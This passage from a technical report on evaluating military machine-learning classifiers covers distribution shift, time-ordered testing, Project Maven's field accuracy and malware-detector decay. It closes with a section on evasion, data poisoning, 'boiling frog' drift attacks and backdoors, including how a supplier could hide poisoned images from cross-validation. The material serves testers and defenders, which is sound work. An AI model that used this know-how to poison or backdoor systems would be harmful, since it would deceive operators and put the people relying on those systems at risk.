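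The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another part of the study for the US Air Force, says that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it. This is a sensible working assumption. A model may happen to do well in conditions missing from its training data, but testers have no evidence that it will.

Gaps are easy to overlook when the categories are broad. If all five snow flights took place on clear mornings after fresh snowfall, the data contain no slush, blizzards or vehicles half buried in drifts. Giving "snow" a weight of 8 would then count those flights eight times as heavily, as if they were also evidence about the missing conditions.

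Conditions can also change while a force stays in one place. The National Academies committee mentions dirt on sensors, slow changes in the landscape and updates to sensor software. It regards detecting such shifts as a major challenge because models cannot reliably recognise data that differ from their training data.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models with the same test score can respond very differently to the same change in conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many failures in deployment to this problem. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

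A simplified version of the classifier shows how this happens. Let *s* be a signal from a vehicle's shape and *t* a signal from the tracks behind it. In the desert data, both equal 1 for every tank and 0 for every civilian car, because tanks leave distinctive marks in sand. The model computes *as* + (1 − *a*)*t* and labels the vehicle military if the result is above 0.5. Since *s* and *t* are equal, every value of *a* gives the same result on every desert image. On a paved road a tank leaves no marks, so *t* is 0 and the result for a tank is *a*. A model with *a* = 0.7 recognises the tank, and a model with *a* = 0.3 misses it. Desert tests cannot distinguish the two models, and chance in the training may determine which one the air force gets.

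D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random numbers. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data, but their results differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The team found this in every application it examined: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

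The variation between models helps distinguish underspecification from a more familiar cause of failures under shift. Sometimes a shortcut works so well on the training data that any model with the best score must use it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If such a shortcut is the whole problem, all the models should fail in the same way. In an underspecified process, some models fail and others do not, so a good model may exist, but the ordinary test score gives developers no reason to choose it.

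They describe three types of stress test, which the classifier's testers could use as follows:

- In a stratified test, they score the classifier separately by terrain, camera or type of vehicle.
- In a shifted test, they score it on data that differ in a known way, such as images from another sensor.
- In a contrastive test, they alter an image in a way that should not affect the answer, for instance by erasing the tracks behind a tank, and check whether the label changes.

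If developers use stress tests to choose between models, testers need new ones for the final assessment, as with any other test data. A good stress-test result for one trained model does not show that a retrained version will also do well, even when both score the same on ordinary tests.

More test sites help only if the shortcut fails at some of them, so one stretch of paved road would be more useful for the classifier than a tenth desert range. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour mostly pointed to the right answer in two groups of images and to the wrong one in a third. Standard methods were accurate on the first two groups and poor on the third. Adding another group in which colour was a good guide left the worst result far from the median, but adding one in which colour mostly pointed to the wrong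 answer brought the two much closer.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Models that score higher on ordinary test data often score higher under shift too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the two across a wide range of models and shifts, including satellite images from later years and other regions. They also found that the correlation was weaker on some datasets, including one of tissue samples from different hospitals.

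If models' test scores correlate with their accuracy in the field, a buyer can use the scores to choose between them, but a safety claim requires an estimate of the field accuracy itself. Suppose three classifiers score 97, 95 and 93 per cent over desert and 60, 55 and 50 per cent over snow. The ranking is the same, but the best classifier still mislabels two vehicles in five over snow. To predict a model's snow score from its desert score, the air force would need snow results for other models, which requires labelled snow images.

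*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares several methods for predicting accuracy under shift from unlabelled images. One method measures how often separately trained models agree with each other on the new images. In theory this works only if the models are well calibrated, meaning that labels they give with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. The models were poorly calibrated on two shifted datasets, one of artistic renderings of objects and one of microscope images of cells. Agreement still ranked them by accuracy almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The higher correlation came from the dataset with the worse calibration. This is good evidence that agreement can rank models, but a tester could not rely on it to certify that a classifier is 90 per cent accurate.

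*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how far performance can drop on new sources, using classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. For a typical classifier, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious text scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6 per cent of the time. A conventional held-out test set gave 0.997. When the researchers held out whole datasets, so that the test texts came from sources absent from the training data, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4 per cent under cross-validation to 8.8 per cent. Every model tested showed this kind of overestimate. Nearly perfect results on some harmless texts raised the average, so it understated the problem for difficult sources. The classifiers read text and had no military use, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to vehicle recognition.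 But random splits cause the same problem with images from the same flight, because they put material from the same source in both the training and test data.

Training methods designed to cope with shift have not removed the gap. Summarizing earlier work, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that large drops in performance persisted on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images, even for methods that excelled on artificial shifts. Another comparison, of 14 methods on seven image datasets, found that most reported improvements came from inconsistent evaluation. A third found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. That narrow range also limits the case for using ordinary accuracy as a predictor, since a correlation that holds across mild shifts may not hold for a move from desert to Arctic winter.

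### What unlabelled field data can reveal

A deployed aircraft collects many images from the new theatre, but at first nobody has labelled them, so they may not be enough to estimate the classifier's accuracy there. Suppose four in ten images show white pickup trucks, and the classifier calls every one of these trucks civilian. If farmers drive all the trucks, it is right about all of them. If a militia drives half of them, it is wrong on a fifth of all images. The images are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these images and the old test data must give the same estimate. Since the true accuracies differ by 20 points, that estimate is at least 10 points off in one case. More images would give a more exact count of pickups but would not show who drives them.

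*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general result of this type for prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. If both inputs and labels may change freely, unlabelled data can determine the distribution of inputs, *q*(*x*), to any precision but leave the distribution of inputs for each label, *q*(*x* | *y*), undetermined. *Entropic Projection Alignment* likewise describes estimating performance under arbitrary shift as ill-posed. Neither paper rules out estimates based on a stated assumption about what has stayed the same.

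Label shift is a useful example, because the calculation is short. Let *t* be the share of military vehicles that the classifier labels military, *u* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly labels military, and π the unknown share of military vehicles in the field. The share of all vehicles that it labels military is then:

*m* = π*t* + (1 − π)*u*, so π = (*m* − *u*)/(*t* − *u*)

In the city example, *t* is 0.93 and *u* is 0.07. If the classifier labels 872 of 10,000 vehicles military, then *m* is 0.0872 and π is 0.02, which matches the 200 military vehicles actually present. The testers have found the new class mix without labeling any new data. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops more refined estimators for the same situation.

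The answer holds only if *t* and *u* have stayed the same. If the city's delivery vans look somewhat more like armoured vehicles than the civilian vehicles in the test did, *u* could rise from 0.07 to 0.0872. The same 872 military labels would then be consistent with a city with no military vehicles.

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the appearance of the classes to change in a restricted way and shows when unlabelled data are still enough to adapt a classifier. Its conditions include that every class still occurs in the new setting and that no combination of some class distributions can match another. An air force could perhaps use intelligence reports to check that every class still occurs, but it could hardly tell from unlabelled images whether the appearance of enemy vehicles has changed only in the permitted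 way.

A few labelled field images may therefore be more useful than many unlabelled ones. If analysts establish the right answer for 100 independently chosen field images and the classifier is right on 67, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy in the field is about 58 to 76 per cent, whatever kind of shift has occurred. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* similarly argues for using scarce labels to learn how reliable an existing model is, since a flexible model retrained on them may fit their random errors. Labels are hard to get in wartime because someone has to find out what each vehicle really was.

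### The Air Force and Maven cases

Public evidence about shift in military systems comes mainly from officials' remarks and journalists, and the most quoted case has changed in the retelling. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

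The 90 per cent was thus the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. The article says only that the program did well in perfect conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. Military Times, retelling the case in 2026, placed the 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original describes a test. Simpson did not give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. The case does illustrate how calibration can break down under shift, as it did in *ODP-Bench*, leaving an operator who trusted the confidence scores with no warning of the errors.

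More evidence exists on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision and later extended to satellite images and targeting. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with closer to 60 per cent for Maven and 30 per cent for Maven in snow.

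Newer accounts draw on a 2026 book about the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, and the latter failure made them useless for assessing battle damage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book in The Economist, reports that models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines.

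These accounts describe more than one kind of shift. Green jungle behind the same kind of object would be covariate shift. Desert training had not covered whether a tank without its turret still counts as a working tank. The review also reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that would be 10,000 false detections, far more than the few hundred real targets it helped to find on its best days. As in the city example, most detections can be false when real targets are rare.

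Even in the desert, the system took time to perform well. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that early algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, and that operators stopped using them. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

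In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the team responded to the failures in Ukraine by gathering more satellite images and pressing companies to retrain the algorithms overnight on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading to Kyiv. The scores began to recover, but she told The Wire China that this took time, which a force may not have in the opening days of a war. The new data were also narrow, and a model trained on tanks queueing along a road may do worse on tanks hidden among trees.

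These reports show a credible pattern, but their figures are weak as measurements. Most of the figures may come from one reporter's sources, since Manson covers the subject for Bloomberg. They are given as accuracy, success rates or detection scores, which may not measure the same thing, and none comes with a sample size or a description of the test. Independent checks are difficult because Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, as Kraus notes. Manson says the team itself had trouble measuring accuracy, partly because it lacked a baseline for human performance. The contrast between 60 per cent and 30 per cent in snow is the most useful figure for a tester because it seems to compare the same system on the same task, although the snow images may also have differed in light, season or sensor.

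### Lincoln Laboratory's advice to testers

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre funded by the US government, advised the Department of Defense to test for distribution shift on purpose. Its report said that in many cases the defence community had not followed established good practice in evaluating models. The report recommends that evaluators build test sets large and varied enough to represent future data, keep them separate from the design data, measure the effect of small changes to the inputs, and test on data from populations that differ from the one assumed in the design.

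To test the last of these, which it calls robustness to distribution uncertainty, the laboratory proposes that evaluators use intelligence and expert knowledge to find realistic datasets unlike the training data, such as ones involving a new sensor or a new enemy weapon. They then measure how far each dataset is from the original, score the model on each, and plot error against distance. Evaluators should prefer a model whose performance declines gradually to one that does slightly better on the original data but then fails abruptly. They may set a more lenient requirement for very different data.

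The curve is harder to draw than it sounds. As a measure of distance the laboratory suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events, or a measure devised by experts. For the classifier's move from 10 to 80 per cent snow, the divergence based on terrain alone is:

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

This divergence depends only on how common each terrain is, so it would be the same if the classifier were 97 per cent accurate over snow instead of 60. If the field contains forest and the training data do not, the divergence is infinite. Evaluators would learn more from a separate curve for each type of change, such as snow cover, camera angle or resolution, where the horizontal axis has a physical meaning. The laboratory's own curves are notional, and the report contains no experiments showing how well such tests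 predict performance in the field.

The laboratory's other advice is easier to apply. Developers can hold out whole categories of data during cross-validation instead of random subsets. Evaluators can score subsets of the test data separately, even when they don't know how common each condition will be, and revise the test set when their picture of the threat changes. The laboratory concedes that this may take considerable investment up front, but considers it worthwhile where the true conditions are uncertain or likely to change. It also asks evaluators to tell operators which assumptions they made, so that operators know the conditions under which the model was tested. Crews flying with the classifier would then know that its snow result comes from five flights and that nobody has tested it over forest.

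## Testing in the order of time, and how fast results age

A classifier's test data become outdated even if the air force keeps flying over the same desert, because armies repaint and replace their vehicles. Testers already have images from different dates, so they can measure this gradual distribution shift before fielding a model by training it on the older images and testing it on the newer ones. A random split hides the effect because it mixes dates across the training and test sets.

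### How a random split lets a model learn from the future

Suppose the air force has images from January to December, and in May a militia starts to drive a new type of armoured pickup. Shuffling the images puts some pictures of the pickup in the training set and others in the test set. The model then recognises the pickup in the test, although a model fielded in April would have had no pictures of it to train on. Cross-validation has the same flaw, since each model trains on images from every month. Splitting by flight does not help, because the pickup appears in images from many flights from May onwards, some of which will be in the training set.

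The simplest replacement is a single cut-off date:

1. Sort the images by date and choose a cut-off.
2. Train and tune the model on earlier images only.
3. Score it on the later images, with a separate score for each month.

The months after any single cut-off date may have been unusually easy or hard, so rolling-origin forecasting repeats the test from several dates. Developers train on months 1 to 3 and test on month 4, then train on months 1 to 4 and test on month 5, and so on. If they also score each model on every later month, they can see how accuracy depends on a model's age.

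Developers often need a gap between the training and test periods as well. Images taken a day apart may show the same parked trucks, so a test that starts the day after training ends is too easy. The gap should also include the time needed to label images. If analysts take a month to identify the vehicles in an image, a model that enters service on 1 June can be trained only on images taken before May.

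The fourth method suits systems that learn in service. In test-then-train scoring, which statisticians call prequential, the system first predicts the label of each new item, the tester records the error, and only then does the system learn from the item. With *e*ₜ equal to 1 for an error on item *t* and 0 otherwise, the score after *n* items is:

E = (1/*n*) Σₜ *e*ₜ

Testers score the system on each item before training it on that item. A long average can hide a recent decline, so testers should also report the score over a recent window. For example, a system that was right on 95 per cent of its first 900 items and 60 per cent of the latest 100 still averages 91.5 per cent.

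### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how far these methods can disagree. The air force has 1,000 images from each of six months. Each month, new models or paint schemes replace 10 per cent of the vehicles in the area, and the newcomers stay. The classifier is right about 95 per cent of vehicles of a kind found in its training data and 55 per cent of the others. Ignoring the effect of training-set size, its accuracy *h* months after its training data end is:

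95(1 − 0.1*h*) + 55(0.1*h*) = 95 − 4*h* per cent

| Test month | Random split | Trained once, on months 1–3 | Retrained monthly | Retrained monthly, labels a month late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 91 | 91 | 87 |
| 5 | 95 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| 6 | 95 | 83 | 91 | 87 |
| Average | 95 | 87 | 91 | 87 |

The random split gives 95 per cent because the training data include every kind of vehicle. That figure would hold in service only if vehicles stopped changing. The other columns correspond to different plans for using the classifier, and the air force should choose the column that matches its own plan. Over these three months, retraining with late labels does no better on average than not retraining, but it is ahead by month 6 and would stay ahead.

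### TESSERACT and Android malware

Malware detection offers some of the best public evidence on time-ordered testing, because apps carry dates, antivirus programs supply labels, and malware writers keep changing their products. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained the classifiers on the 2014 apps and scored them separately on each of the following 24 months.

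They set three constraints on a realistic test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android did not offer when the older apps came out.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share expected in use. Pendlebury and colleagues settled on about 10 per cent, after finding estimates from 6 to 18.8.

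They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision, the share of malware alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two of the classifiers, DREBIN and MAMADROID, had the following scores with 10 per cent malware in both training and test data:

| Test | DREBIN | MAMADROID |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
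| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

MAMADROID's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on data in which 86 per cent of the apps were malware. A high proportion of malware can almost completely hide the effect of time. With 90 per cent malware in both training and test data, testing in time order lowered DREBIN's score only from 0.98 to 0.94 and MAMADROID's from 0.97 to 0.96. But a program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test.

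To compare classifiers over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the Area Under Time, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, then:

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] Σₖ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MAMADROID and 0.64 for a deep-learning classifier. But DREBIN did better than the deep-learning model in the first few months, so a buyer who could update often might have preferred DREBIN. The AUT cannot show this, because a classifier whose F1 stays at 0.6 has the same AUT as one whose F1 declines evenly from 0.9 to 0.3. The monthly F1 curve is therefore needed to judge when to replace a model.

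Averaged over the two years, the two classifiers' precision was still 0.75 and 0.77, but recall was only 0.48 for DREBIN and 0.20 for MAMADROID. MAMADROID raised 274 false alarms and missed 5,689 malicious apps. This kind of failure should worry military users because an operator would have seen few false alarms and might have thought the classifier was working well.

When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the classifiers every month on all the new apps, DREBIN's AUT rose to 0.82 and MAMADROID's to 0.68, still below their cross-validation scores. This required 71,988 labels, which would take 900 days at 80 manual labels a day, an estimate they cite for an average company. That is longer than the test period. Labelling only the 1 per cent of apps about which the classifier was least certain took 709 labels, or nine days' work, but raised the scores less, to 0.71 and 0.46. All these gains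 are probably somewhat overstated, because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle and the experiment used settled ones, which a company retraining every month would not yet have.

How far the scores fall also depends on which apps are in the dataset. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in performance between two representative Android datasets covering the same period. The 0.58 and 0.32 are therefore poor guides to performance on other data, even other malware data. Random splits are still common. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes them as routine in tests of network intrusion detection systems.

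### From a decay rate to a shelf life

Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, proposed using such tests to estimate a system's shelf life, the time it is likely to last before it needs complete retraining. Their study, by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, found that distribution shift affects the standard datasets for network intrusion detection and malware classification. They recommend that testers divide the data into segments, use the segments to estimate a rate of decay, and then infer the shelf life. Their key findings give no general figure for the rate of decay or the shelf life. Given the differences that Chow and colleagues found, a figure from one network would be of little use on another.

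In the invented example, accuracy starts at 95 per cent and falls by 4 points a month. If the air force requires 85 per cent, the shelf life is:

(95 − 85)/4 = 2.5 months

A model's shelf life is counted from the end of its training data. If the shelf life is two and a half months and labelling takes a month, the model has only a month and a half left when it enters service. The rate of decline is also uncertain. If the tester can only narrow it to between 3 and 5 points a month, the shelf life is between 2 and 3.3 months, and a cautious air force would use 2.

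Few military datasets would allow even that much precision. Suppose the 50 flights behind the vehicle classifier took place over ten months, five in each. With the within-flight correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the accuracy for one month has a standard error of about 6 points, so testers could not distinguish a drop of 4 points between one month and the next from chance variation. They would have to pool several months or fly more. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024), in another volume of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, describe a similar problem with aircraft spare parts, where splitting the failure records among depots and bases would leave too little data in each part for an algorithm to learn anything useful. Splitting by date creates the same problem, and discarding old data makes it worse. Steier and colleagues note that where only recent data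 are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how good the system can be.

As an additional check, they recommend standard statistical tests for a change in the data, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes one measured feature, such as the brightness of an image, and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in two periods:

D = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Here *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of images in each period with brightness of at most *x*. With 100 independent images from each period, a gap of about 0.19 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 10,000 from each, a gap of 0.02 is significant, though a change that small may do no harm. The test misses concept shift because it uses no labels. A tester can treat a significant result as a reason to check for lost accuracy, but needs scored predictions to estimate a shelf life.

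A falling score does not always mean that the model has aged, because the later months may simply have been harder. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies models that predict suicide attempts from hospital records, separates the two by scoring an old model and a new one on the same year. Its measure of ageing after *h* years is the average, over all available years *t*, of:

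(AUCₜ − AUCₜ₋ₕ)/(AUCₜ − 0.5)

AUCₜ is the score of a model trained and validated on year *t*, and AUCₜ₋ₕ is the score of a model trained *h* years earlier and tested on year *t*. Subtracting 0.5, the score of a random guess, expresses the loss as a share of the new model's advantage over chance. If the new model scores 0.85 and the old one 0.78, the loss is 0.07/0.35, or a fifth.

Published rates of ageing vary widely. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that followed four medical models for two and a half years. The study found that they could stay effective for more than a year before a gradual decline made retraining necessary. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a model trained once, on news from January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the model trained once had about 30 per cent higher perplexity,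 a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

For some systems, elapsed time alone is a poor measure of how far test results have aged. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that AI agents can degrade after deployment even with frozen models, because the memories they store drift from one session to the next. The paper's tests trace the degradation to how agents compress, confuse, revise and maintain those memories. An agent in a busy headquarters might therefore degrade faster than an identical one in a quiet headquarters, and testers would have to count sessions as well as months when estimating how long a test result stays valid.

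### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a model that passed a test on later data and then failed. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate, from web searches, the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with official figures and kept the 45 that matched best. They fitted the model to data up to March 2007 and tested it on the following season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011) that the model did about as well on that season as on the earlier ones.

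Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, within months of its launch. The correlation between its estimates and the official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in that wave. Nearly half of the model's search volume came from searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these than the number of flu cases would have suggested. The pandemic also began in spring, and people may search differently when they fall ill outside winter. Every season in the original data, including the one held out, was ordinary winter flu, so testing in time order could not reveal the weakness.

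Google launched a rebuilt Flu Trends model in September 2009, about six months after the pandemic began. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that the model's estimates followed the national rise and fall of flu-like illness closely for three seasons. R², a measure of how well the two series move together, was between 0.88 and 0.98. In the 2012–13 season the model estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6 per cent of doctor visits, when the true peak was 6.1 per cent, and it overestimated the size of the whole epidemic by a factor of 2.7. R² for that season was still 0.90 because the estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times, so anyone who checked only R² would have missed the failure.

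The first version of Google Flu Trends had been in public use for less than a year when it failed, and most of its good years were ones that Google had used to build it. The usual summary, that the model worked for years and then failed, is therefore only partly right. Over the whole period studied, national R² fell from 0.91 on the fitting data to 0.64 in use for the first version, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the second. Google revised the model again for 2013–14, but Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reported a preliminary analysis suggesting that the changes had not solved the problem. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

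Researchers still disagree about the cause of the later error. Olson and colleagues suggest changes in search behaviour and differences between epidemics, while *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, points to heavy news coverage of flu. Google also kept altering its search engine, which may have changed what people typed. Knowing how quickly flu searches had drifted in earlier winters would not have helped anyone forecast any of these possible causes.

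### Peacetime decay and the opening of a war

A model's shelf life is a forecast. Let *D*(*s*, *h*) be the accuracy lost by a model whose training data end at date *s* when a force uses it *h* months later. Testers know *D* only for past dates. To apply the average loss at each age to the next model, they must assume that the loss depends on the model's age *h* and hardly at all on the starting date *s*. They can check this by comparing decay curves from different starting dates, but if all those dates fall in peacetime, the curves don't show how accuracy changes when a war begins.

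In the worked example, each month a model loses 4 points because a tenth of the vehicles change. Suppose that on the first day of a war half of the vehicles in view are of unfamiliar kinds, because the enemy has brought up reserves and covered its trucks with nets. A model trained on data up to the day before is then right 95 − 0.5 × 40 = 75 per cent of the time, which is 10 points below the requirement, even though none of its shelf life has passed.

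Opponents cause such breaks on purpose. Armed forces hold back some radar and radio settings, known as wartime reserve modes, so that others cannot study them in peacetime. A classifier of radar signals trained on years of peacetime recordings will have no examples of these modes, and its decay curve will not show how much accuracy it will lose when an opponent starts using them.

More sophisticated extrapolation does not solve the problem. Madaan and colleagues tested whether developers could prepare a model for the future by averaging the parameters of its past versions, or by pushing the parameters further in the direction they had been moving. No method consistently beat the latest model across tasks that included classifying land use in satellite images over several years. Sometimes the best step was backwards, towards the parameters' past values. They conclude that without strong assumptions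 about how the data change, the future can be arbitrarily different.

A reasonable reply is that forces still spend most of their time at peace, and a decay curve gives them a usable retraining interval for those years. Past data can predict changes such as new civilian vehicles, worn sensors and gradual rebuilding. The curve also helps a ministry decide how many analysts to employ for labelling. Without one, the ministry has only general advice, which is clearly worse than an interval based on measured decay. For example, the US defence toolkit Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* instructs readers to retrain models "frequently enough to remain relevant".

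The reply holds only if the data cover at least a full year and several starting dates. A classifier trained in spring may perform worse through autumn and recover the next spring, so anyone relying on a six-month curve would mistake a seasonal effect for lasting decay. The reply also depends on the force treating the interval as a maximum. A sensible expiry date for the vehicle classifier would be two months after its training data end, or the day the force moves to a new theatre, meets new enemy equipment or goes to war, whichever comes first.

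Frequent retraining in peacetime can leave a force less prepared for war. Developers may drop older images to make room for recent ones, and the older images may be the only ones from the last war. The force should keep those images as a separate test set and score every new version of the system on them, even if they lower its average score.

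## Attack: why average scores miss what an opponent can cause

Reweighted scores, time-ordered tests and tests on old wartime images measure how often a system errs when nobody is trying to make it err. An opponent who learns that the vehicle classifier mislabels trucks with a certain paint pattern will put that pattern on every truck, even if the pattern was rare in the test data.

### Average error and worst-case error

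As before, the average error rate in use is the expected loss:

R(*f*, *U*) = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Here E means the average over *U*. For the worst case, let *B*(*x*) be the set of all versions of an image that an opponent has the means to bring about, including the unaltered image itself. The worst-case error rate is:

W(*f*, *U*, *B*) = E[max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)], with the maximum over all *x*′ in *B*(*x*)

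R is the share of vehicles that the classifier gets wrong, and W is the share that an opponent could make it get wrong. W is never smaller than R, but it can be much larger. Suppose that the classifier mislabels 67 of 1,000 unaltered vehicles, and that for each of another 533, some paint scheme within the opponent's means would make the classifier mislabel it. Then R is 6.7 per cent and W is 60 per cent.

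More test images of the ordinary kind will not reveal W. Suppose that a certain pattern always fools the classifier and occurs naturally in one image in a billion. If the images are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 test images contains it is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000 ≈ 0.00001

Suppose a certain pattern makes a classifier misidentify any truck it is painted on, but appears by chance in only one of every billion images. Testers would need about three billion images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the pattern once. Even an exact average error rate would barely reflect it, because the pattern would cause only one error per billion images. An opponent with a copy of the classifier can use a computer to search for the pattern. Once the opponent has found it, painting it on every truck raises the error rate on trucks to 100 per cent.

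Most opponents will manage less than that. If they treat a share *a* of the vehicles, and the classifier mislabels a share *S* of those, the error rate in the field is (1 − *a*)R + *aS*, of which ordinary tests measure only R. With R at 6.7 per cent, *S* at 90 per cent and *a* at 30 per cent, the error rate in the field is 31.7 per cent.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, would attack such a system to assess it. In an evasion attack, the opponent gives the model an adversarial input without changing the model itself. The paper's examples include a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from a program that detects people.

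Poisoning happens earlier, when someone alters the training data or their labels. A system that learns in service gives an opponent more time to do this. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes "boiling frog" attacks on programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything else. The attacker makes the traffic slightly odder each day, until the program accepts traffic it would have flagged at the start. Smith and colleagues point out that an intruder with access to the computer could instead replace the stored model or change the alarm threshold.

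Backdoors are the hardest of these attacks for a tester to find, because the model behaves normally until the backdoor's trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes three ways to plant one: poisoning the training data, editing the model's parameters, or altering its architecture. In one experiment the report cites, poisoning 1 per cent of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor, and in others 0.005 per cent was enough.

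Cross-validation can miss a backdoor. Suppose the classifier's developers start from a network that someone else trained on public photographs, and that person taught it to label anything bearing a small yellow square as a civilian car. An early experiment on image classifiers showed that backdoors can survive further training on clean data. All five cross-validation models would start from the same contaminated network. If none of the 10,000 images shows a yellow square, no fold triggers the backdoor, and the score doesn't reveal it. The final model starts from the same network, so it has the backdoor too.

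Poisoned images in the developers' data can also go unnoticed. Suppose a supplier adds the square to 100 images of military vehicles and labels them civilian. A random five-fold split puts about 80 of these in each training set and about 20 in each test fold. The model learns to classify vehicles with the square as civilian and does so for the 20 test images. These answers match the false labels, so they are scored as correct.

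A grouped split would help if all 100 images came from one flight. The model tested on that flight would have trained on no images with the square, so it would label most of the vehicles military and appear to make up to 100 errors. Testers who checked each flight's error rate would probably notice. The supplier could avoid this by spreading the images over all 50 flights, two on each.

Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, a task the National Academies committee calls intractable. A patch of five by five pixels in 256 shades of grey allows 256²⁵ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. Many similar patterns may set off the same backdoor, which makes the search somewhat easier. But a trigger can also be a colour filter over the whole image or an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that leave the images unaltered and mislabel some of those containing an object such as a red car.

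### Measuring attack success

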